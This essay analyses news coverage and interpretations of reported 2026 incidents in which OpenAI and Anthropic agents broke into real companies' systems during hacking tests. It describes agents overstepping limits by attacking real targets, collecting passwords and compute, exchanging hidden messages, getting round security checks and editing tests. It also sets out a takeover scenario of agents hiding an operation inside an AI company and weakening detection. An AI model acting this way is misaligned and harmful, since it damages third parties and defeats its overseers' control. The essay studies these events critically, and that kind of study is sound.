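Many reporters made the agents the subject of the sentence. Boone, writing for the Associated Press, said that OpenAI's system had hacked another company "on its own". The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) said that the agents "went rogue", and Wells wrote in the Wall Street Journal about "rogue OpenAI agents". Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) called the events a "rogue AI incident" and mentioned a "secret messaging board". According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't "swarm and escape". TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned* used "went rogue" for Claude and also gave Anthropic's drier description, "failure of operational security".

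Some headline writers were more careful. CalMatters put "rogue" in quotation marks in its headline, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) left the agents out of the headline and named what the company had allegedly failed to do. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quoted the suit's allegation that OpenAI had tested its technology without the necessary safeguards and monitoring.

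"On its own" is accurate in that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But OpenAI had told them to hack something, and had deliberately turned off the filters that normally block hacking. A reader who doesn't know this may think an ordinary chatbot started hacking without being told to.

"Rogue" is more misleading because it suggests that the agents had turned against the purpose OpenAI gave them, when in fact they pursued it much too hard. Rebels would probably have dropped the test once they were free to do something else, but most of the agents' activity was about passing it. "Escape" has a similar problem, because the agents went outside to reach something they thought was useful, not to get free for its own sake.

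Calling the agents rogue doesn't seem to have protected OpenAI from blame. Wells's story uses the phrase "rogue OpenAI agents" shortly before Bonta's statement that "OpenAI is responsible". But most of these stories were about a lawsuit, so the reporters would have named the company whatever they called its agents. Coverage from July, before anyone had sued, would be a fairer test.

Wording that presents the company as the actor can mislead too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a press release about a coalition of 15 states, says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but the public never had access to the model behind most of the attack.

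### Were these just badly run tests?

Ross McKerchar of the computer security company Sophos called the OpenAI break-in "more of a containment story than an attacker story". In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, he drew the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure and said that familiar security practices still decide the outcome. Some readers on LessWrong also blamed ExploitGym. One wanted researchers to stop using it because it involves instructing agents to hack and then giving many of them impossible tasks.

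Others were more suspicious. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, an analyst joked that Anthropic was boasting of beating OpenAI three break-ins to one. The article also says that none of the hacks would have happened without prompting, and that it is unclear whether the models are escaping on their own.

The marketing claim is hard to test here. A break-in shows that a model is capable, and Anthropic published its report only nine days after OpenAI's announcement. But Anthropic had also notified the organisations it harmed, and any of them could have told the press, so it had good reason to speak first whether or not it thought the story would impress customers.

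McKerchar is right that better containment would have prevented the damage, and Anthropic agrees that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But faulty settings explain only how the agents could reach real systems. They don't explain why Mythos 5 carried on when the evidence suggested that its targets were real, or why OpenAI's agents went looking outside the test at all. The prompting argument doesn't explain this either, because the prompts specified practice targets and the agents chose the real ones.

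At least one incident is hard to attribute to a misconfiguration. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

The events at OpenAI also had a precedent in earlier tests, where agents were leaving one another messages by 26 June. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, after which OpenAI paused some of its tests, fixed a weakness and wiped the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day new agents were exchanging messages again. This supports both sides, because the behaviour came back without anyone encouraging it, and OpenAI had left the agents a way to do it.

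Isolation is also less practical outside a test, because companies sell agents to work on the internet and in customers' computer systems. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything, and that the safeguards on its public models would add protection. It also says Claude should behave well even when other protections fail. That seems a reasonable standard, since employers expect their staff not to break into other people's property, even when it is left unlocked.

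### What the break-ins establish

People who take takeover warnings literally saw the attack as confirmation. When LessWrong featured METR's report, the person introducing it wrote that "what was predicted has been observed", referring to resourceful agents that deceive and cooperate to pursue a fairly dull goal.

This is largely right about the first steps of the literal risk argument. The agents pursued a short description of what OpenAI wanted, in ways that OpenAI didn't want and that harmed a third party. When one approach failed they tried others, so by Bennett's test it is useful to say they wanted something. They also behaved roughly as instrumental convergence predicts. Agents with many different tasks collected passwords, computing power and internet access, because these could help with almost any task.

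There is less evidence that the agents would resist correction. They tried to get round security checks that blocked their next step. But some handed their notes to other agents as their own runs were ending, and some wrecked their own runs in risky experiments. Instrumental convergence doesn't predict that they would try to keep running in these cases, because an agent that believes it has already failed has little use for more time.

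Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, goes further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity. She says the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. Those cases typically involved one agent editing a test, while in this one more than a thousand agents worked together for days. She thinks another jump of that size could motivate agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that they will probably be capable of this within six months. They could then bring newer models into the operation and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed over more of its work, they might gain control of how it builds its next models.

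Cotra's percentage measures how far events have moved along the path she describes, not how likely they are to reach the end. A climber at Everest's base camp is about 60% of the way to the summit by altitude, but most people who get there go no higher. The remaining steps in her story also differ in kind from the earlier ones. The agents would need a goal that lasts beyond the test, and would have to hide from people looking for them and survive being found. Cotra says that these agents "were really not trying very hard to be sneaky", though she thinks they easily could have been if they had been trying to fool human investigators.

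Neither investigation found agents doing what those steps require. Anthropic saw no goals beyond the assigned task. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to beat a check that didn't exist, and hadn't found a general way to beat it by 13 July. Hugging Face ended their access by ordinary means. One reader of Cotra's post doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description and suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task. That description fits the evidence better but is only mildly reassuring, because the literal risk argument is about such systems.

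We also can't infer from the break-ins how often agents will behave like this. In its first review, Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That figure may understate how often Claude breaks in when it can, because the review covered only runs in which Claude could conceivably have reached the internet, and many of these may have given it no real opportunity. The 80% figure for Mythos 5 has the opposite problem, because Anthropic designed that test to have no permitted solution. The rate in ordinary use depends on how often agents meet both a task they can't complete within the rules and a way around those rules, and nobody has measured that.

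A forecast of takeover depends most on what the agents would have done with a different goal or more power. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. That will be hard to answer now, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the model that about 95% of the agents ran on, and told the investigators that even its own researchers can't use it.
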